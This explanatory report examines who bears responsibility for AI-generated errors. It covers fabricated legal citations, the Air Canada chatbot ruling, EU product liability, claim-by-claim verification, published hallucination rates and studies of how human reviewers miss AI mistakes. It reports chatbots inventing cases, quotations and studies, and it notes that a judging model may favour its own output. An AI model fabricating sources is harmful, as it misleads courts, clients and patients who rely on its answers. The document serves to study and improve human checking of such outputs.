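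Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The quarterly figures fell during 2026, however, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the last quarter, though they may still rise. They total 1,390, so more than 200 of the entries added since the December count are apparently cases from before 2026 that Charlotin found late.

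Counts of UK cases depend on the method. Lee (2026) reached 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling that he attributed to a senior judge.

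Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The numbers are small compared with everything that courts decide in a year, but they include only fabrications that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. Courts are better than most workplaces at finding fabricated sources because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look up each case. But that lawyer has no reason to point out what Hicks describes as arguments that quietly hurt the client.

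Professional duties do not bind everyone who files a court document. Hicks reports that most decisions in the database involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) found that lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed invented material had most often used chatbots. A court can reject self-represented litigants' arguments or order them to pay costs, but no regulator can discipline them. They may be able to find out whether a case exists but still not know whether it supports their argument.

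Lawyers who buy a specialised legal tool are still responsible for checking its output. These tools retrieve real documents before they answer, but leading ones hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer can't know whether a particular answer is accurate without checking it.

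Some lawmakers and courts have begun to specify what checking involves. UNC Law Library reports that one US state's court rules now require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". In January 2026 California's Senate passed a stricter bill, SB 574, which barred lawyers from filing any citation they had not personally read and verified. Reading the case matters because a lawyer can confirm in a legal database that it exists without noticing that it supports the other side.

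### Customers and clients who relied on the deployer

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused him the reduction. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him and that he could have followed the link.

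In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. He received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The claim was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to almost any company that lets a chatbot answer its customers.

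In both Moffatt's case and *Mata*, responsibility fell on the party that offered the information to someone else as its own. Moffatt relied on the airline to describe its own policy, and the court in *Mata* relied on the lawyers to describe the law. Being able to check the information doesn't fully explain the outcomes, because Moffatt won even though he could have checked the answer with one click, which was less effort than the lawyers who lost in *Mata* would have needed.

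In another example, Australia's employment department paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the review in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book she had not written. He found around 20 errors in all, including an invented quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a model from OpenAI, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

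The department maintained that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. Even if so, a client pays a consultancy partly for evidence it can trust without repeating the research. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department found the invented sources before publication, and there was no opposing lawyer to look for them, as there would be in a lawsuit. Deloitte had sold the review as its own work, so the department did not need to find out which model had failed or pursue its provider.

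A deployer that answers to outsiders for an AI output can still hold its own staff to account. Bot Mutiny describes an English police officer who uploaded a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother to Copilot and asked for a personal statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest possible sentence. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but condemned the practice, and the officer was no longer on frontline duty afterwards. Checking the facts carefully would not have fixed the statement, because a personal statement has to express what the person herself wants to tell the court.

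### Whether the user is the right person to check

Three arguments favour placing the duty on the user, and each is stronger for some outputs than for others. A lawyer with an AI-written brief can open every case it cites. But if the warehouse buys a tool that combines a dozen measurements into one productivity score, using weights the vendor keeps secret, a manager may be unable to check its scores. In this hypothetical case, the vendor built the tool from day-shift records, and it underrates people who work at night. The manager sees a low score for one of her few night workers. His file is in order, he has taken no leave, and nothing she can look up contradicts the score.

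Users know what an output is for, but the provider of a general chatbot cannot tell in advance whether a user is writing a novel, where an invented court judgment would be harmless, or a court filing, where it would be serious. This is a good argument for holding the lawyer responsible. It does little to excuse the warehouse's vendor, which designed and sold the score for judging employees and so knows its purpose as well as the manager does.

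Users also control what happens next. A lawyer decides whether to file the brief, and nobody can file it in her name without her consent. The manager may have much less control. Her employer chose the software, set the targets and may expect her to explain every recommendation she rejects. If the score led to an unfair dismissal, her employer had most of the control, because it could have bought another tool or told its managers to disregard the score for night workers.

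The economic argument for holding the user responsible comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the costs of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For an invented citation, this is usually the lawyer, who can look up ten cases in perhaps half an hour, while a provider would have to make its model right about every case in every country. For the night worker's score, it is the vendor, which can compare the scores of day and night workers across all its customers. The manager has too few night workers to tell whether the score is biased or the employee is slow.

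Even for citations, the user is not always the person who can most easily prevent an error, because a lawyer's check corrects one brief while a better model can improve every brief drafted with it. Robert reports that Charlotin largely attributes the fall in new cases during 2026 to better models and tools, and regards hallucination as mostly a technical issue. If Charlotin is right, providers may have prevented more false citations than warnings to lawyers have. Providers can improve their models without taking over the lawyer's duty, because she can still catch the remaining errors.

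If providers such as OpenAI bore all the liability for false answers, users would have less reason to check them, and the companies would probably refuse legal and medical questions or charge much more to answer them. People who cannot afford a lawyer would lose a source of help that is imperfect but often better than nothing. This is a reason to leave users responsible for checks they can make, but not for blaming them for errors they could not have found.

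*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examines how people are blamed for failures of automated systems over which they had limited control. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame and protects the system and those who built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve was stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators.

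The lawyers in *Mata* do not fit this description. They had access to law reports, nobody forced them to use ChatGPT, and they stood by the invented cases after the other side questioned them. The warehouse manager fits it well, because she would have to sign a dismissal whose real cause was hidden in the vendor's data, and her signature would make the mistake look like hers. A reviewer who has access to the evidence but no time to read it falls between the two, and it is usually fairest to blame whoever set the timetable.

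Critics of user responsibility also point out that users lack access to a model's training data, sources and reasoning. This is true of nearly every commercial system, but it does not always matter. A lawyer doesn't need to know why a model produced a false citation to discover that it is false, because he can look it up in a law report. The manager has no comparable way to check a score. Without the vendor's test results, or at least a comparison of scores across shifts, she can only trust the score or ignore it. If a user lacked independent evidence, the time to consult it or the authority to act on it, responsibility for the error should move to whoever could have provided what was missing.

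### Moving responsibility back to the provider

A provider can make checking possible by disclosing what it knows about its system. The AI Act's high-risk duties will require this of some providers from December 2027, but a deployer can ask for the same information before it signs a contract. The warehouse should ask what data the vendor used to build the score, how often the score is wrong, and for which groups of workers. It should also ask the vendor to report updates, since an updated model may make different mistakes. If the vendor refuses to answer, the warehouse's managers won't be able to review the score properly.

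Large customers can also negotiate who pays. Some providers already cover intellectual property claims in their standard terms. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the company indemnifies customers who build on its models against such claims by third parties over model outputs, with exceptions such as when the customer knew or should have known of the infringement. This would not help an airline in Air Canada's position, because a false statement about fares does not infringe intellectual property. The airline would need a separate promise about accuracy and a liability cap well above the fees it pays, and small businesses and individuals can rarely obtain either.

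European product liability law gives injured people a claim that no contract can remove. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the provider was careless.

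Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software fails to mark a bleed on a brain scan, the radiologist also misses it, and the patient suffers lasting injury. If the software was defective, its provider is liable to the patient, and the radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the provider owes her. The provider may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the provider refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

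The directive also limits the effect of disclaimers. A provider cannot exclude or cap its liability to the injured person by contract, and according to the directive's recitals, a warning does not by itself make a defective product safe. However, a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Someone who injured himself by following a chatbot's advice despite a clear warning might therefore receive less than the patient, who had no part in reading the scan.

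Most of the people whose harms this section describes could not claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's fare, Deloitte's fee or the night worker's lost wages. Only natural persons can claim. It is also unclear how the directive applies to chatbots, because under its recitals information is not a product. A court could decide that a chatbot's false medical advice is mere information, or that the chatbot is defective software.

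EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. People generally cannot sue a private company on the basis of a directive that their country has not yet implemented. If a government misses the deadline, an injured person has to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Products already on the market by the deadline remain under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software.

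A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the losses that product liability leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. A worker or job applicant might have used it to find out how a system had scored them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Such claims still depend on each country's rules of fault and evidence.

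### A division of tasks

The table assigns each task to the party best able to do it. A person who uses a chatbot at home has no deployer or reviewer, so he has to do the reviewer's checking as well as his own.

| Role | Before use | For each output | When an output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Test the system for the purpose it is sold for, and disclose its error rates and known weaknesses | Link claims to their sources, and signal missing data | Repair the system, warn deployers, and pay where a contract or product liability law requires it |
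| Deployer | Choose tools whose results staff can check, and negotiate access to test results | Give reviewers the records, time and authority they need | Compensate customers and clients, then find out why review failed |
| Reviewer | Learn which errors the system tends to make | Compare the output with independent evidence, and refuse to approve what she cannot confirm | Report the error, and answer for the checks that she was able to make |
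| User | Decide whether the tool suits the purpose | Read the sources before relying on the output, and tell the reviewer which parts AI produced | Correct the work, and tell everyone who received it |

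## Checking an output and its sources

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026), physicians in the US and the Netherlands said they check AI answers by relying on personal knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the answer, or asking the model more questions. Some also look at the answer's references. A doctor's own knowledge can expose an absurd dose, but an invented study looks as ordinary as a real one. Rereading the answer adds no evidence from outside the system.

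It is safer to take the document apart and test each claim against its source. Suppose that the company that runs the warehouse has sites in England and Ireland. Its human resources director asks a chatbot to draft a paragraph for the board on how managers should review the software's dismissal recommendations. She receives this text, which is invented for illustration:

> A 2024 study by Marlowe and Teague in the *Journal of Workplace Automation* found that managers catch 96% of wrong dismissal recommendations. Our software made 400 recommendations last year, and about 5% were wrong, so fewer than one wrong dismissal would have got through. According to the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, a manager who examines one recommendation in twenty provides meaningful human involvement. Under Article 113 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act's duties on human oversight have applied in Ireland since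 2 August 2026.

### Splitting the text and ranking the claims

The director first splits the paragraph into claims that could each be true or false separately. The opening sentence contains two claims: that the study exists and that it found 96%. The next sentence contains a count, an error rate and a calculation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) argues for checking individual claims in medicine because even answers that draw on retrieved documents can contain false statements, and a long answer may mix them with true ones.

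She then ranks the claims by the harm an error would do, not by how doubtful they look. The ICO claim comes first, because if it is wrong the company will dismiss people without the safeguards the law requires. The 96% comes next, because the board would use it to decide how far to trust its managers. The AI Act date can wait, because if it is wrong the company will prepare too early, which costs money but harms no employee. In medicine, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Citation integrity in the AI era* of citations that distort risk estimates, eligibility criteria or clinical recommendations, and a doctor would check those first.

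### Finding the source and opening it

To find out whether the Marlowe and Teague study exists, the director searches for its title in a library index and looks for the journal's website. She finds neither the article nor the journal, because the chatbot made up both.

A search may miss a real source because the index doesn't cover the journal or the search itself failed. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026), an audit of five models in orthodontics, counting failed lookups as missing sources raised the measured hallucination rate from 74.2% to 89.8%. A chatbot may also cite a real source with the wrong details. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with an identification number that belonged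 to an orthodontics paper. The director should therefore search by title as well as by link, and try a second index. If she still finds nothing, she takes out the 96% because she can't show the board where it comes from. She doesn't have to prove that the chatbot invented the study.

The ICO's draft guidance exists, and a link to it would work. But when she opens it and searches for what it requires of a reviewer, she finds that a person must consider every decision and that spot checks are not enough, which is the opposite of what the chatbot claimed. If she had stopped after confirming that the document was real, she would have approved the most harmful sentence in the paragraph. A good habit is to write down the source sentence that supports each claim, and to treat a claim as unsupported if she cannot find one.

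*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, treats it as three separate questions whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's intended use. A list of references under an answer usually helps only with the first question, and not always reliably.

### Dates, omissions and arithmetic

The AI Act sentence passes both checks so far. The regulation exists, and Article 113 gave that date when the EU published it in 2024. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027, so the director has to look for amendments as well as read the original text. For other documents, she would look for a newer edition, a retraction or a successful appeal. She should also check a source's status, since the ICO could still change its draft. Even a current, official source may cover the wrong place. ISD's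 *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six models on US election questions, points out that voting procedures differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next.

Omissions are harder to find because there is no sentence to look up. Before she reads the draft, the director can list what the board needs to know, then check the draft against her list. The list would include the UK employee's right to contest a solely automated dismissal and the GDPR rules that already apply in Ireland, but the chatbot's paragraph mentions neither. The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, found a similar gap in chatbots' election answers, which were often technically accurate but did not direct voters to official sources.

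Finally, she redoes the calculation. Company records can confirm the 400 recommendations and the error rate, which give 20 wrong recommendations. If managers reviewed all 20 and caught 96%, they would miss 0.8, so the arithmetic is right. But in the same paragraph, the chatbot proposes that managers examine only one recommendation in twenty. On average, a manager would see one of the 20 wrong recommendations and the other 19 would go through unseen. Checking the arithmetic alone would not have revealed that the chatbot used a number that didn't fit its own proposal.

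### The lawyer who removed the quotation marks

In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that they had revised with generative AI. The other side found that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected version, but the judge wrote in an order of 1 July that they had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis" (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*).

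One surviving passage cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people legally bound to act in another's interest, almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organisation they serve. *Perconti* is a real Delaware decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit, and the judge found that it does not contain the principle. The lawyers had told the court that their authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Searching a legal database for the case name would have confirmed that *Perconti* exists, but not that it supports the argument.

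Deleting the quotation marks turned a false quotation into a false paraphrase, which is harder to detect because nobody can search for the exact words. A reviewer who finds an invented quotation should check whether the source supports the idea at all, and delete the sentence if it doesn't.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. In July, the court ordered him to explain whether he had personally reviewed the underlying decisions when he made the correction, and it later ordered him to pay $2,500. Any manager could likewise ask a reviewer whether they had personally reviewed the underlying sources.

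Other courts have seen the same kind of error. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. A firm that responds to the earlier scandals by checking only whether each case exists will miss these errors.

### How often sources fail

Published error rates vary widely, mainly because researchers give the models different tasks and count different things as errors.

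Models that work from memory invent many references. Topaz and colleagues took 69 biomedical passages, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of the responses, the title matched no paper in four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses had every detail right. Often the model named the correct first author but invented the co-authors. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. The task may have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves fabricated and a suitable real paper may not have existed.

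When AI models can search the web, most of the sources they cite exist, but many do not support the claim they are cited for. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write research reports and then opening the pages they cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Another AI model made these judgements and failed any claim it was uncertain about, so the claims that failed were not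 all false. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

Onweller and colleagues also found that the share of supported claims fell as the models searched more. When they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained relevant. A long reference list is therefore not a good reason to check an output less.

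Errors in individual statements add up over a whole answer. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe SourceCheckup, a system that splits medical answers into statements and compares each with its cited source. They applied it to seven models and 800 questions, and doctors independently confirmed the results. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, but a reader who acts on a whole response faces a higher risk, because nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

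*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three each had them in fewer than 25%. According to the security association ASIS, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% within the year on questions comparable with an earlier BBC test.

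These answers date from mid-2025. Forum AI later tested four chatbots, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two tests used different chatbots, questions and criteria, so their results don't show whether news answers have improved.

The most recent figures, on voting, come from an NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). A consultancy put voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A reviewer who ranks claims by harm would look for these errors first. The error rate was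 one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the web version.

Error rates also rise when researchers count omissions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An organisation that wants to know its error rate should decide in advance whether a missing fact counts as an error, then test the product it uses on the kinds of questions it asks.

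### Using a second AI model as a checker

A second model is most useful when it has the source in front of it and a narrow question, such as whether a given page supports a given claim. The director could give it the ICO's draft and the sentence about spot checks and ask for the exact words that support the sentence. She can then search the draft for those words. If they are missing, she knows that the model's answer is unreliable. If they are there, the model has saved her from having to find the passage, and she can judge the ICO's own words in context.

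A model that answers from memory gives her much weaker evidence. The document may not have been in its training data, and the lawyer in *Mata* got a confident "yes" when he asked ChatGPT whether an invented case was real.

AI checkers make mistakes even when they have the source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic checker that traces citation errors in research systems where several AI agents pass information to one another. On 50 sentences that people had also classified, the checker gave the same label 76% of the time. It had to choose among six labels, which is harder than answering yes or no, and the human annotators did not always agree with one another. This is good enough to decide which claims a person should read first, but not to approve a document that nobody has read.

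Results from the same study are a reason to give the checker one source at a time. Components that summarised a single document made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, while one that summarised everything a search had returned made mistakes in 62%. The comparison is only a rough guide, because these components were writing summaries rather than checking them, and some ran on different models.

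A second model may share the first one's errors, which is the main limit on using it as a checker. Suppose a report contains ten wrong claims and the checker normally detects 80% of wrong claims. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, about two errors will remain. But if six of the ten come from an outdated rule that both models learned in training, the checker will accept all six and miss about one of the other four, leaving about seven. Choosing a model from another company helps somewhat, although companies train their models on much of the same public text. Onweller and colleagues also warn that a model acting as judge may favour its own output.

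Ordinary software avoids this problem for checks that need no judgement. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a web address works and looks for an archived copy. The share of dead links in their answers fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model in a preliminary test used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, so someone has to read the page.

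### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can do much more of the checking. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

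Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, regardless of whether a person or an AI model wrote it or how persuasive it looks. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the proof without reading 17 million lines. A second AI model, by contrast, estimates whether an argument is sound, and can be wrong for the same reasons as the first.

But people must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(*s*), which takes complex numbers and is closely connected with the distribution of the primes. The hypothesis is that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. If the formal statement had covered only zeros up to a certain height in the complex plane, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of it, although mathematicians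 had already established such limited results by computation. If ζ had been defined incorrectly, a valid proof could have been about the wrong function. To rule out such errors, a mathematician has to read the final statement, the definitions behind it and the axioms used, which are a tiny fraction of the whole.

Most office documents cannot be checked this way. Nobody has a formal definition of when *Perconti* supports an argument about fiduciaries, or fixed rules for working that out from the judgment. A reviewer can use software to redo the sums, test the links and match the quotations, but she has to judge what the source means herself.

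### When checking costs more than the AI saves

AI saves time only if prompting, checking and the expected cost of missed errors total less than doing the work unaided:

*P* + *C* + *E* < *U*

Here *P* is the time spent on prompting and editing, and *C* is the time spent on checking and repairs. *E* is the number of errors the reviewer can expect to miss, multiplied by the average loss from each, and *U* is the time the work would take without AI. All four are in minutes, so she has to convert a fine or a lost client into working time.

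Suppose a report with 20 citations would take her three hours to write unaided. With AI, she spends 15 minutes on prompting and editing. She then spends 4 minutes checking each citation, which is long enough to find the source and read the relevant page, but not to read a forty-page judgment. She misses one bad citation in ten and needs 10 minutes to replace each one she catches. The table compares two tools. The first gets six of the 20 citations wrong, which is close to the 30% of statements that Wu and colleagues found to be unsupported. The second, better tool gets one wrong.

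| | Six bad citations | One bad citation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and editing | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Checking 20 citations | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Replacing the bad ones she catches | 54 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time saved, before missed errors | 31 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Errors she can expect to miss | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Cost per missed error at which AI stops paying | 52 minutes | 760 minutes |

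With the weaker tool, AI is worthwhile only if a missed error does less than about an hour's worth of harm on average. That may be true of an internal note, but hardly of a court filing. With the better tool, AI is still worthwhile when a missed error does an average of twelve hours' worth of harm. Her unaided work would contain some errors too, and their expected harm belongs in *U*, which makes the comparison slightly more favorable to AI.

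Checking still takes 80 minutes with the better tool, because she cannot tell in advance which citation is the bad one. She can shorten it by cutting the citations her argument doesn't need. If eight are enough, she can read and check all of them in 32 minutes.

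## Estimating how many errors reviewers will catch

A reviewer might miss only one bad citation in ten, but citations are unusually easy to check because she can open each source and read it. In two experiments, doctors judged heart sounds or mammograms with an AI's suggestion beside them. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctors were also wrong in roughly 40% to 80% of cases. Reviewers also reject correct outputs, so an organisation has to estimate how often they make each mistake before it can say whether review will help.

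### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory covers both missed errors and false alarms. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s, partly to study radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI and have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

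In this theory, every draft ruling arouses some suspicion in the Nevada referee. Wrong drafts arouse more on average, but some of them look sound and some correct drafts look odd. She rejects a draft when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong drafts from right ones, and her response bias is her general inclination to accept or reject. Sensitivity, written *d′*, follows from her two rates:

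*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. If the referee catches 70% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of correct ones, the two *z* values are 0.52 and −1.64, and the difference between them, *d′*, is about 2.2. If she rejected correct and wrong drafts equally often, *d′* would be 0, however many errors she caught. A common measure of response bias is the average of the two *z* values with its sign reversed, which is 0.56 here. A positive figure means she leans towards accepting.

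Suppose Nevada's tool improves until only 20 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. The referee catches 14 of the 20 and misses 6. She also rejects 5% of the 980 correct drafts, or 49. If every wrong rejection produced a wrong ruling, her review would raise the number of errors from 20 to 55.

The table compares her with three other referees who have the same sensitivity but set their thresholds differently.

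| False alarm rate | Catch rate | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct drafts rejected, of 980 | Wrong rulings if every wrong rejection does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| 1% | 44% | 9 | 10 | 21 |
| 5% | 70% | 14 | 49 | 55 |
| 20% | 91% | 18 | 196 | 198 |

When a manager tells referees to be more suspicious, they move down the table. They catch more errors and reject more correct rulings, but get no better at telling the two apart. To improve at that, they need better evidence, more skill or more time, which depend largely on how the agency arranges their work. A high catch rate on its own proves little, since a referee who rejected every draft would catch every error.

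The total of 55 is a worst case because it assumes that all 49 wrong rejections end in wrong rulings. If the referee rejects a correct draft but reaches the same result after reopening the file, she loses only time. Her review reduces the number of errors as long as fewer than 14 of the 49 wrong rejections, or about 29%, end in a wrong ruling.

A second look at the rejected drafts can achieve this. Suppose a colleague with the same two rates independently examines the 63 rejected drafts, and the agency departs from a draft only if both referees reject it. The colleague will confirm about 10 of the 14 real errors and let the other 4 through. She will also repeat 2 or 3 of the 49 wrong rejections. Together with the 6 errors that the first referee missed, that leaves about 13 wrong rulings, for only 63 extra readings. But if the colleague trusts the first referee's objections instead of checking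 them, the total goes back up to 55.

Review also does more good when errors are common. At the 90% success rate in Nevada's contract, 100 of the 1,000 drafts would be wrong. The same referee, without a second look, would miss 30 of them and spoil 45 correct drafts, so errors would fall from 100 to 75. In this worst case, her review reduces errors if more than about one draft in 15 is wrong, and adds errors if fewer are.

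### Teachers, doctors and recruiters who let errors through

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. Some teachers saw a list with four correct answers, which made 5 too harsh, and others saw a list with only one, which made 5 too generous. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark, and told the others that an AI grading system had.

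When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.6 points away. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the colleague group's distance from the fair mark. When the mark was too generous, the averages were 1.9 points for the colleague group and 1.8 for the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

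The original mark influenced teachers more than the label saying who had given it. That mark was three points off, and roughly half of the error or more remained after review, even when teachers thought a colleague had given the mark and could see which answers were correct. People are therefore poor at correcting a number they are shown, whether or not AI is involved. The AI label made this somewhat worse for harsh marks. If the same is true of benefits decisions, reviewers would leave wrongful refusals in place more often than wrongful awards.

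The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give an employer no reason to assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers. Each teacher marked only one exercise, no real student's grade depended on it, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers might take more care over their own pupils' work, but they would have less time and no list of correct answers.

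Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a system that reviewers trust begins to fail. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. In the final block, the images on the screen also didn't match the sounds, which was a further sign of a malfunction.

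In the first block, the participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly, compared with 90% for the AI alone. They must have rejected about 10% of the AI's correct recommendations if they caught none of its errors, and about 21% if they caught them all. In the final block, every recommendation was wrong, so the participants' accuracy, 58%, was also their catch rate. This was only slightly better than the 50% they would have scored by ignoring the AI and guessing at random.

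In the three later blocks, the participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people without it. Their trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, six of the 48 said unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

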